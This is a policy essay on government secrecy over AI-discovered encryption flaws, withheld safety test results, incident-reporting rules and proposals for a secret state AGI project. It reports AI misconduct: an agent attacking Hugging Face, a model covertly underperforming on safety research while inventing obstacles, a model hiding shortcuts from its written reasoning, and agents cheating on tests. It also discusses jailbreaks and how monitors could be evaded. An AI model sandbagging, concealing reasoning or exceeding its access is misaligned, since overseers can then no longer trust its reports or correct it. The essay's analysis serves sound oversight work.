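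More seriously, nobody outside a small circle can check the claim that the December weaknesses pose no immediate threat. Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, explains how outsiders test such claims. When an attack is complete and fast, its discoverer can share the code so that anyone can confirm that it recovers secret keys. An attack that only speeds up a very long calculation is harder to check. Even a computer-verified proof needs human experts to confirm that the theorem means what its authors think it means.

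A group of 21 cryptographers reviewed the November paper and published its judgement. Neither the government nor the companies have announced a similar review of the December findings. Such a group could examine the method in confidence and then report how serious it is and whom it affects. The group would have to be small, because a leak would do more harm than it would have done in November, when the paper under review posed no practical threat.

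### When the judge can also use the flaw

The US government already has a procedure for a similar choice. When an agency learns of a software flaw that the maintainer doesn't know about, it can tell the maintainer, who will repair it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into a foreign government's computers. In November 2017 the White House published the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which gives this decision to a board of officials from agencies including the Treasury, the State and Commerce departments, Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the CIA.

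An agency that learns of a new flaw reports it to the board's secretariat, which notifies the other members within one working day. They have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. The board then considers how many people use the product, how likely adversaries are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and how much intelligence the United States could collect by using it. If the members cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council. The board must reconsider each flaw it keeps secret at least once a year.

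In 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws to maintainers or the public through this process, according to its unclassified report to Congress. It had first considered ten of them in earlier years. It did not publish the number it kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell what share it disclosed.

The NSA supplies the secretariat and also has the most to gain of any member from keeping a flaw secret. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the agency had used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a weakness in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. Former officials described the intelligence it brought in as extraordinary. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, hackers built it into WannaCry, a program that locked computers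 around the world and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Earlier disclosure would not have protected everyone, since many victims had not installed the repair, but it would have given them years rather than two months to do so.

AI models increase the number of flaws that reach the government, and they may also cause some flaws to bypass the process. The charter allows agreements with private partners that restrict what the government may disclose. If officials learn of a flaw while testing a company's model under the nondisclosure terms of Executive Order 14409, the flaw might fall under such a restriction and never reach a vote.

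The government now also has an AI clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, a central office that collects reports of software flaws and passes them to the people who can act on them. Anthropic's scans of open-source software have produced far more reports than volunteers can handle, and a central office would help by removing duplicates and putting the worst flaws first. But a central store of unrepaired flaws also tempts thieves and the government's own hackers. Companies will have reason to trust the clearinghouse only if a published rule requires every report to go to the maintainer by a fixed deadline and bars officials who break into computers from seeing the report until the repair is out.

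The NSA, whose job includes reading foreign communications, has the same conflict of interest over the encryption weaknesses. It received them, helped decide what the public would learn and asked the companies to let it coordinate further research. According to Axios, the NSA was already using Mythos Preview in April. In August, NSA official Tim Kosiba described "a lot of conversations" in the industry about access to models, according to Defense One (2026).

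The NSA's public conduct counts in its favour. It urged a faster move to new encryption, and every organisation that moves becomes harder for the NSA to read. But this evidence is incomplete. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* shows that the detailed advice was for the government's own sensitive networks, and upgrading does not protect any foreign messages the NSA has already recorded.

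### The unexplained seeds

The NSA's history with encryption gives reasons for both trust and suspicion. In the 1970s it helped IBM strengthen a cipher, later the national Data Encryption Standard, against an attack that academic researchers did not publish until around 1990. IBM kept the attack secret at the agency's request, and the stronger cipher protected users who did not know about it. But the NSA also encouraged a shorter key, which made it easier to break the cipher by trying every possible key. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the agency had built in a secret way to predict the numbers, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year.

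That history made it hard to trust the elliptic curves in a US standard adopted in 2000. The NSA had generated each curve by putting a long number, called a seed, through a hash function and building the curve from the result. This was meant to show that nobody had deliberately picked a weak curve. But someone who knew of a secret weakness in one curve out of a million could try seeds until they got a weak curve, and the NSA never explained where its seeds came from. One of its employees remembered that they came from a joke phrase, and people spent years guessing the wording. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer.

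Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes how an internal Claude model solved the puzzle in under half an hour in October 2026. The seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result, which makes a backdoor much less plausible.

As far as anyone can tell, the silence had protected nothing. A few sentences and the program, published in 2000, would have let anyone repeat the calculation and spared the curves a quarter of a century of suspicion. The lesson for 2026 is to record now, in a form outsiders can check later, who found the weaknesses, when, and why officials withheld them. One of the curves, P-256, was cleared only briefly. Seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Google and Mozilla said they would move away from it.

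### Physicists and flu researchers

Scientists have previously had to choose between hiding a method and hiding its existence. In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish work on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April it reported in *Nature* that splitting a uranium atom releases several neutrons, which meant that a chain reaction was likely. A voluntary system worked better in 1940, after war had begun. A committee under Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to hold back papers on fission but record the date they received each one, so that authors would still get credit.

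The system kept some methods from Germany, including the measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. It was worse at hiding that Americans were working on fission. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, searched American journals for responses to a discovery of his own and found that articles on fission had stopped appearing. He correctly inferred that this meant a bomb project and wrote to Stalin. His letter was not decisive, because Soviet spies were already reporting on the subject.

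There is often no general remedy for a biological weapon, so publishing a method is more dangerous and a warning without details is less useful. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. That December an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details. The researchers paused their work the following month.

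The plan was to give the details privately to scientists who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds. Nobody could say who would choose these scientists, or how to stop the details from spreading once hundreds of people in many countries had them. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication. The board then reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers were published that spring and summer.

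This case fits Swire's information-sharing category, in which a disclosure helps attackers and defenders a lot, and it shows that selective sharing needs an institution to run it. A later group built one after finding a weakness in DNA screening. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) reports that AI could redesign known toxins so that companies selling made-to-order DNA would not recognise them. The researchers told the companies and screening firms first and helped them update their software, which then caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. They published the finding about ten months after they began sharing it privately. The method is not public, but outsiders can apply to a nonprofit that decides who may see the sensitive data.

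### How long the secret lasts

Keeping a software flaw secret makes sense only while nobody else has found it. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often outsiders find such flaws. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined about 200 flaws from a private stockpile and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7 per cent of them each year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 4,000 flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, and estimated an annual rate of 15 to 20 per cent.

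If a fraction *r* of flaws turns up elsewhere in each period, the chance that somebody has found a given flaw after *t* periods is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>

If others find 5.7 per cent of flaws each year, the chance that someone else has found a given flaw is 25 per cent after five years, a risk a government might reasonably take. At 20 per cent a year, the chance is 67 per cent. Both yearly rates were estimated before models could search code by themselves. If many groups run similar models over the same programs and 20 per cent of flaws turn up elsewhere each month, which is an invented figure, the chance reaches 74 per cent in six months, and an annual review would come too late.

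Rivals' abilities have been converging about that fast. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and on 1 September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The NSA (2026) and two other agencies have warned that Chinese companies are copying American models' abilities through distillation on an industrial scale, so locking up the weights slows others down less than it might seem.

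Two companies have separately found weaknesses in current encryption, though it isn't public whether they found the same ones, and a third had reported rapid progress. The NSA's request for a pause could reach American companies but not Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument for continuing the research. It also supports treating the secrecy as temporary, because once a hostile government has the method, hiding it mainly keeps it from the people who could study the damage.

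Secrecy therefore gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use that time. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) summarises a June order that requires federal agencies to move their most valuable systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use. Britain wants its highest-priority services to finish by 2031 and everyone else by 2035, and Whitehouse called that timetable sufficient, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. OpenAI and Anthropic, which know exactly what they found, had planned to move their own systems over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

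## Safety findings: who needs them and what secrecy costs

Organisations could protect themselves against the encryption weaknesses without knowing the method, because the remedy was to move to new standards. Safety findings rarely have such a simple remedy. Suppose tests show that an AI agent managing hospital records sometimes deletes one and then reports that nothing has changed. General advice won't help a hospital much, because its staff need to know what the agent does wrong and when. Other companies whose agents may have the same fault need to know this too.

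Safety findings range from working jailbreaks to undesirable tendencies in a model's behavior, so who could misuse a finding and who needs it depend on the type of finding.

| Finding | Who could abuse it | Who needs it, and why | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour | Almost nobody, unless it includes a prompt that triggers the behaviour | Other developers, to look for the same fault; operators, to decide what to entrust to the model; legislators, to judge whether companies are in control | Which signs the developer's monitors look for |
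| Weak safeguards | Criminals, if they learn the wording of a jailbreak | The developer, to repair them; operators, to add protections of their own; the public, to judge a company's assurances | The wording, until the repair is ready |
| Incidents | Hackers, while the security hole is still open | Victims, to limit the damage; developers who run similar tests; legislators | Unrepaired flaws and victims' private data |
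| Test methods | Developers who want a better score; foreign intelligence services | Researchers, to check that the test measures what it should | The test questions |

A weak safeguard in one model often matters to other companies. In 2023 the computer scientist Andy Zou and colleagues developed jailbreaks using openly published models and found that many of the jailbreaks also worked on commercial models.

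Incidents show most clearly why legislators need safety findings. After OpenAI admitted that its agent had attacked Hugging Face, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked the company for a briefing (MLex, *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident*, 2026). A week later, 19 House Democrats asked the Speaker to have the heads of the largest AI companies testify (MLex, *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say*, 2026). By late August, Taylor could list similar break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's systems during tests (*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). Taylor, who set up the US government's testing centre, argued that powerful systems need public safety tests that people can interpret. By then the centre had stopped publishing most of its results.

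### The halt to CAISI's reports

In late 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it had run with its British counterpart. Its later published assessments were mostly of Chinese models. NIST (2025) reported in September that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January, which gave many businesses a reason to read the results.

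The centre assessed the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November and published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model the centre had tested. The centre also published advice for other testers, including a write-up on how AI agents cheat on tests.

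Even so, by May 2026 it had published only a few of its more than 40 evaluations.

In June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the order. (Hindustan Times reprinted the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.) The centre kept testing models and sharing results with other agencies.

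The White House did not publicly explain the halt. A spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were carrying out the President's AI plans together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* links the halt to officials' concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Some officials saw it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. The Journal also reported that in May the White House had told the centre to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement gave no test results, so removing it did little to hinder attackers. This makes the struggle for control a more plausible explanation, though officials may have had both reasons.

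On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the President's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He agreed that the NSA's expertise was essential and that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that open findings help all researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He thus saw the reports as useful in the competition with China, and asked the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

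The halt was not complete. On 17 July CAISI released its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model by a Chinese company, and that month it also published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with UK AISI. The GLM-5.2 assessment contains much that one might expect a security-minded government to withhold. For example, the model refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step, which could help a criminal decide which model to use.

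The assessment even includes results for an American model. On a test of writing exploits for flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, Mythos Preview, with some of its safeguards switched off, scored 57 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for GLM-5.2. Officials evidently thought Mythos Preview's score was safe to publish.

The government may have had good reasons for treating the safeguards of Chinese and American models differently. GLM-5.2's weights are public, so anyone can remove its safeguards, and a report that they are weak adds little to the danger. Safeguards on a closed American model help keep criminals from using its abilities. Z.ai had also published its model for anyone to test, whereas American companies hand over unreleased models in confidence. These reasons support withholding details, but they don't explain why the public cannot learn whether the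 government found an American model's safeguards strong or weak.

Trump's own AI Action Plan had told the centre to publish evaluations of censorship and party propaganda in Chinese models. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the centre had reportedly also left such findings out of its latest evaluations. The findings on DeepSeek's party narratives had been useful to people choosing a chatbot, and it is hard to see how an attacker could have exploited them. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, the blocked reports, the removed announcement and the changes of leadership.

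The centre's leadership had been unstable. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and in early November the head of NIST was still acting director. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, critics of the centre's closer ties to the White House worried that officials there might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the President might bring the centre more money.

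The centre still publishes its testing methods. On 24 November it released a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until 22 February. Outsiders can now criticise how the government tests models, but they usually can't see the results.

Britain faces the same threat but has kept publishing. In July AISI reported that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models was now smaller than the six to ten months it measured in 2025, and it named the open models it tested. Network defenders can use this to estimate when criminals will have the abilities that only closed models have today.

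### What developers learn from each other's failures

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as a plan to rewrite a test. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed fewer shortcuts openly, but a larger share of the shortcuts it took went unmentioned.

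A developer who made the same mistake and counted only the shortcuts that its model admitted would think the model had improved. A warning from a company that had looked more closely would help that developer greatly and be of almost no use to an attacker. Google gave the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

OpenAI reported a different fault in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while helping with safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed fewer of the graded items in the safety version.

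The drop was correlated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Instead, the model did poor work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but the company couldn't find the exact cause.

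Other developers therefore have no fix to copy, but any company that uses a model for safety research can run the same test by presenting the same tasks in two ways and comparing the scores. Government agencies that use AI to build monitoring tools could do this too, because if officials trust a tool that a model has made worse without their noticing, it is more dangerous than having no tool.

No law required either company to publish its report, and each report embarrassed its company. This is good evidence that some developers share bad news voluntarily. But a company decides which failures to describe, and outsiders rarely learn what it left out. When the research group METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in October, it saw examples that the public could not, and they made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence had suggested.

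### Leningrad and Chernobyl

In the Soviet nuclear industry, knowledge of a failure at one reactor did not reach the people who ran similar ones. On 30 November 1975, part of the core of the first reactor at the Leningrad nuclear power station overheated, and a fuel channel broke. The reactor was an RBMK, a type that uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to cool the fuel. In most reactors the chain reaction slows when the cooling water boils away, but in an RBMK it could speed up, especially at low power with most of the control rods pulled out.

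The Soviet Union built more reactors of this type, including four at Chernobyl in Ukraine. In 1983 engineers starting up a new one at Ignalina in Lithuania confirmed a second fault. The control rods had graphite sections at the lower end, so rods entering the core from the top position briefly increased the reaction in its lower part. In the wrong conditions, pressing the emergency button would speed up the reaction for a few seconds before slowing it.

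Both faults contributed to the disaster of 26 April 1986. During a test, the operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were running it at low power and had withdrawn far more control rods than the rules allowed. When they pressed the emergency button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

In their first report on Chernobyl, in 1986, the nuclear safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly blamed the operators. Their second report, INSAG-7, gave much more weight to the reactor's design in 1992. The advisers noted that some experts considered the Leningrad accident a precursor of Chernobyl. The Leningrad accident had led to only limited changes. The organisations that ran the reactors exchanged so little information that Chernobyl's staff didn't know what had happened at Leningrad or why. The Leningrad station belonged to the ministry that built nuclear weapons,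 while Chernobyl belonged to the energy ministry.

A full report might not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster. The operators broke rules they knew, and telling people about a danger is not always enough. After the discovery at Ignalina, the reactor's chief designers informed the other plants and announced restrictions on how operators could use the rods, but the restrictions were never put in place, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would not arise. Still, the operators at Chernobyl did not understand that pulling out so many rods could make the emergency button itself dangerous. If they had, they would have had a much stronger reason to stop the test.

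The secrecy also protected very little. Knowing that a Soviet reactor was unstable at low power would hardly have helped the United States attack the Soviet Union. The far bigger risk of disclosure was embarrassment, as it was for the Air Force when it kept its accident report from the widows in *Reynolds*.

The Soviet stations all ran the same machine, whereas AI companies run different models and replace them within months. But the companies train their models in similar ways, and Google's accident could happen to any developer that penalises shortcuts. Because new models arrive so quickly, a warning that takes a year to reach other companies may come too late.

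### Arguments for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to do well on them without making it better or safer at anything else. Similarly, American regulators announced in 2015 that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the standard emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. Researchers had noticed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

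CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows how a secret test can expose a misleading score. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test that asks a model to repair real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42 and 78 per cent. PortBench measures a different skill, rewriting a program in another language, so GLM-5.2 may just be worse at that. But because PortBench is private, CAISI could rule out that the model had seen its questions.

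CAISI described PortBench and published the scores, but kept the tasks private. Scale AI did the same with DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test that it developed with the centre and announced in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best got about 67 per cent. The questions covered chemistry that could serve good or harmful purposes, and the models often answered even when they had recognised the danger. The published results show that the models' caution is unreliable, and developers can't train on the questions because they remain private. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST's own testing programme, launched in August, also uses data that developers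 can't see.

The need to protect test questions therefore doesn't justify secrecy about what a test measures or how models scored. The classified benchmark for covered frontier models also has a secret threshold. Its defenders can argue that it tests for attack skills officials don't want to name, but officials could still let a few cleared outside researchers check the test for mistakes.

A stronger objection is that criminals can use reports of weak safeguards. Even without the wording of a jailbreak, they could use a ranking of models by how easily their safeguards fail to decide where to start. This matters most for a closed model with exceptional abilities, and during the few days or weeks that a repair takes. The objection supports telling the developer first and publishing later, as researchers did with the flaw in DNA screening. It also supports some secrecy about monitors, because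 developers train new models on text from the internet, and a later model might learn how to avoid a monitor from a detailed account of what the monitor overlooks. OpenAI's admission that its monitors mostly missed the problem is much less specific than such an account.

The last argument for secrecy is that companies tell the government more if it promises to keep the information confidential. Testers depend on companies' cooperation, since companies can refuse to hand over a model with its safeguards removed. If every test leads to an embarrassing report, a company may offer its next model later, with fewer features to examine, or not at all.

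American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers who make or witness a mistake can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons, so others can learn about the failure without learning who reported it.

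A confidential reporting system like NASA's would be harder to run for AI. NASA receives reports from a great many people, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so readers could often guess which one a report described. Companies may also fear punishment more than publicity. Amazon's report of a jailbreak in June ended with two of Anthropic's products switched off for weeks, and the next company to find a jailbreak may hesitate to tell anyone, even in confidence.

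### What developers must report

No general federal law requires a report when an AI model fails, but two states have passed their own reporting laws. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares these with the rules in the European Union and China. The rules differ mainly in who receives a report and how little of it reaches the public.

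| | What developers report | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or the police and other authorities if lives are in danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Companies' safety plans, and from 2027 an anonymous yearly summary of incidents |
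| New York, RAISE Act (signed December 2025, due to take effect in 2027) | Safety incidents | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | Companies' safety plans and a yearly report from the office |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death | Summaries of safety plans where needed to reduce risk |
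| China, cybersecurity rules and AI guidelines | Cybersecurity incidents, including those at AI services | Internet regulators, and the police for critical infrastructure | Within 4 hours for larger incidents, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | What the authorities decide to announce |

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is one way for a company to show that it meets the binding duties in the AI Act. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies less reason to avoid reporting.

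China's deadlines are the shortest, but they come from a general rule on network security. Its AI guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the country's standard emergency plan of prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules deal mainly with harmful content and security failures and do much less about catastrophes. They want regulators to require companies to test for the most dangerous abilities and to announce beforehand which precautions each result will trigger. Chinese companies can already test without publishing the results. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly checked whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it has not disclosed what it found.

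California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most of the failures that other companies could learn from. It covers a death or injury after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. Google's training accident almost certainly falls outside the law, and OpenAI's finding about safety research probably does too.

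*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST's CAISSI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in October, is broader. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits or security measures. An agent that obeys a hacker's hidden instructions doesn't count, because somebody did direct it. The guidance also covers near-misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become control incidents but did not. Near-misses are worth including because, as at Leningrad, an accident that does limited damage can reveal a fault that will do much more elsewhere.

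The last three of the ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The NSA has thus put its name to a document that recommends telling the public about AI failures. But all ten practices are voluntary. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which covers a workshop with more than 400 participants, still lists sharing information about incidents among the areas that need more work.

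None of the four sets of rules in the table requires a developer to warn its competitors, who are often best able to learn from the incident. An official who receives a report may pass on a warning, but has no duty to do so quickly. In California, other companies may have to wait for the yearly summary, and by then the leading developers may have replaced their models several times. The state's first summary is due in 2027. Because so few companies are covered, officials will have to choose between describing an incident clearly enough for engineers to learn from it and keeping the company's name secret.

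## Secret state control of the strongest systems

Hiding a whole model, like hiding a safety finding, denies other people a chance to protect themselves, but it also lets officials keep the model's capabilities for themselves. Guarding the weights closely raises little objection, but citizens, legislators and other governments have good reason to ask whether such a model exists, who directs it and what they use it for.

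A government could gain sole control by building the strongest model itself or by taking over the company that built it. It could also leave the weights with the company and make sure nobody else uses the model. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 could lead to this, because the order doesn't limit how long a new model can be restricted to trusted partners. If the NSA were the only partner, it would have sole use of a private company's best model, and the public might not find out, since the government keeps the partners' names secret. Nothing suggests that officials have done this, and the company would have to agree.

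### The case for a government project

The best-known proposal comes from *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner (2024) forecasts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The last stage will happen in a SCIF, a room secured for classified work. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he expects the leading companies to merge, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, and democratic countries to form a coalition.

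One of his reasons was the risk of theft. He thought that start-ups could not withstand spying by a hostile state, and that private AI projects "might as well be directly delivering superintelligence to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) shows how much there is to protect, with chapters on the chip supply chain, the staff, and the signals that computers give off while they work. Harris and Harris blacked out parts of the published text and randomised the length of the gaps so that nobody could use it to guess the missing words.

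Companies need help against foreign intelligence services, but a government can give them guards, vetted staff and warnings about spies without deciding what their models are used for. A single project would also put the best methods in one place, where one spy like Klaus Fuchs could reach them.

Aschenbrenner also wanted a "sane chain of command". If several companies are racing, each has a reason to cut its safety tests short because a competitor might do the same. One project with one leader could stop without losing to a domestic competitor. This is probably his best argument, although the project would still be racing against China.

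His last reason is democratic. He objected to "random CEOs" running the country's most important defence project, much as the government's lawyers later objected to Anthropic setting limits on the Pentagon. But voters can remove a president only for things they know about, so they would not control the model if the project were secret, even though an elected person would. This argument therefore supports a public project much better than a secret one.

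So far politics has not followed Aschenbrenner's forecast. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's predictions and found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. The government's commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response that Aschenbrenner expected.

Washington has also moved closer to the industry in ways that would not give it sole use of any company's best model. On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters he was open to partial government ownership of AI companies, an idea he shares with Senator Sanders, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that several developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing power to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses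 AI for science.

A government may not need sole use of the strongest systems either. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that AI may turn out to be more like electricity, which thousands of businesses use to make different things. An army could then keep its own uses secret and leave the rest of the industry alone. The paper grants that governments would lock everyone else out if advanced AI were one all-powerful machine. In 2026, AI looks more like electricity in most of the economy, but the strongest hacking models are already an exception.

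Other critics think the comparison with the atomic bomb is harmful. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. *Against Aschenbrenner* applies the idea of securitisation and concludes that Aschenbrenner's essay makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. That is hard to prove, but Chinese officials can also read the essay's forecast of a secret American project, and could respond to it.

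### A design for a central project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) works out how a government could run a centralised project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual work, without losing control of what it built. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, and she takes no position on whether the government should centralise the work.

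In her design, Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the project. The engineers would have to present a safety case to the board before they started training a large model, after the main stage of training, before anyone in the project used the model for its research, and each time they wanted to give the model access to more computers or data. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. Unless a supermajority of the board was convinced, the project would stop there.

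A junior engineer who saw something alarming during training could also have the run halted at once through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model so that it could not manipulate them. Increasingly senior people would have to approve keeping the halt in place. The president could order a halt too, for example during a diplomatic crisis. Engineers who disagreed with a decision could complain anonymously through a representative, and a panel from outside their chain of command would settle the matter.

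The Manhattan Project shows why she wants binding powers. Its leaders consulted a panel of four physicists whose advice they were free to ignore. Other scientists objected to using the bomb on Japanese cities without warning, and in July 1945 seventy of them in Chicago signed a petition to President Truman, which never reached him. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had left Los Alamos some months earlier, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. He agreed to tell his colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons, so his departure could not lead them to question whether they were still in a race.

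Hastings-Woodhouse wants to prevent the same misjudgement by separating the office that tracks Chinese progress from the team that builds the model, because the builders would benefit from exaggerating that progress. She also admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time, and a president who had started it to beat China might well not accept that.

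The design is much better at preventing accidents than abuse. The board rules on whether a model is safe to train or use, and as far as possible stays out of what the government does with it. Her study doesn't cover the risk that a central project would concentrate power, though she asks others to take it seriously. Her list of crises to plan for includes an attempt by insiders to seize power, which might be met with an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That could work against a group of engineers, but if the president were behind the attempt, the armed forces would have to act against their own commander.

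### Fewer people who can refuse

Abuses of power have usually required the cooperation of many people. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The third in line carried out the order, but the public outcry forced Nixon to give up tapes he had been withholding, and he left office the next year. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and the coup collapsed after commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

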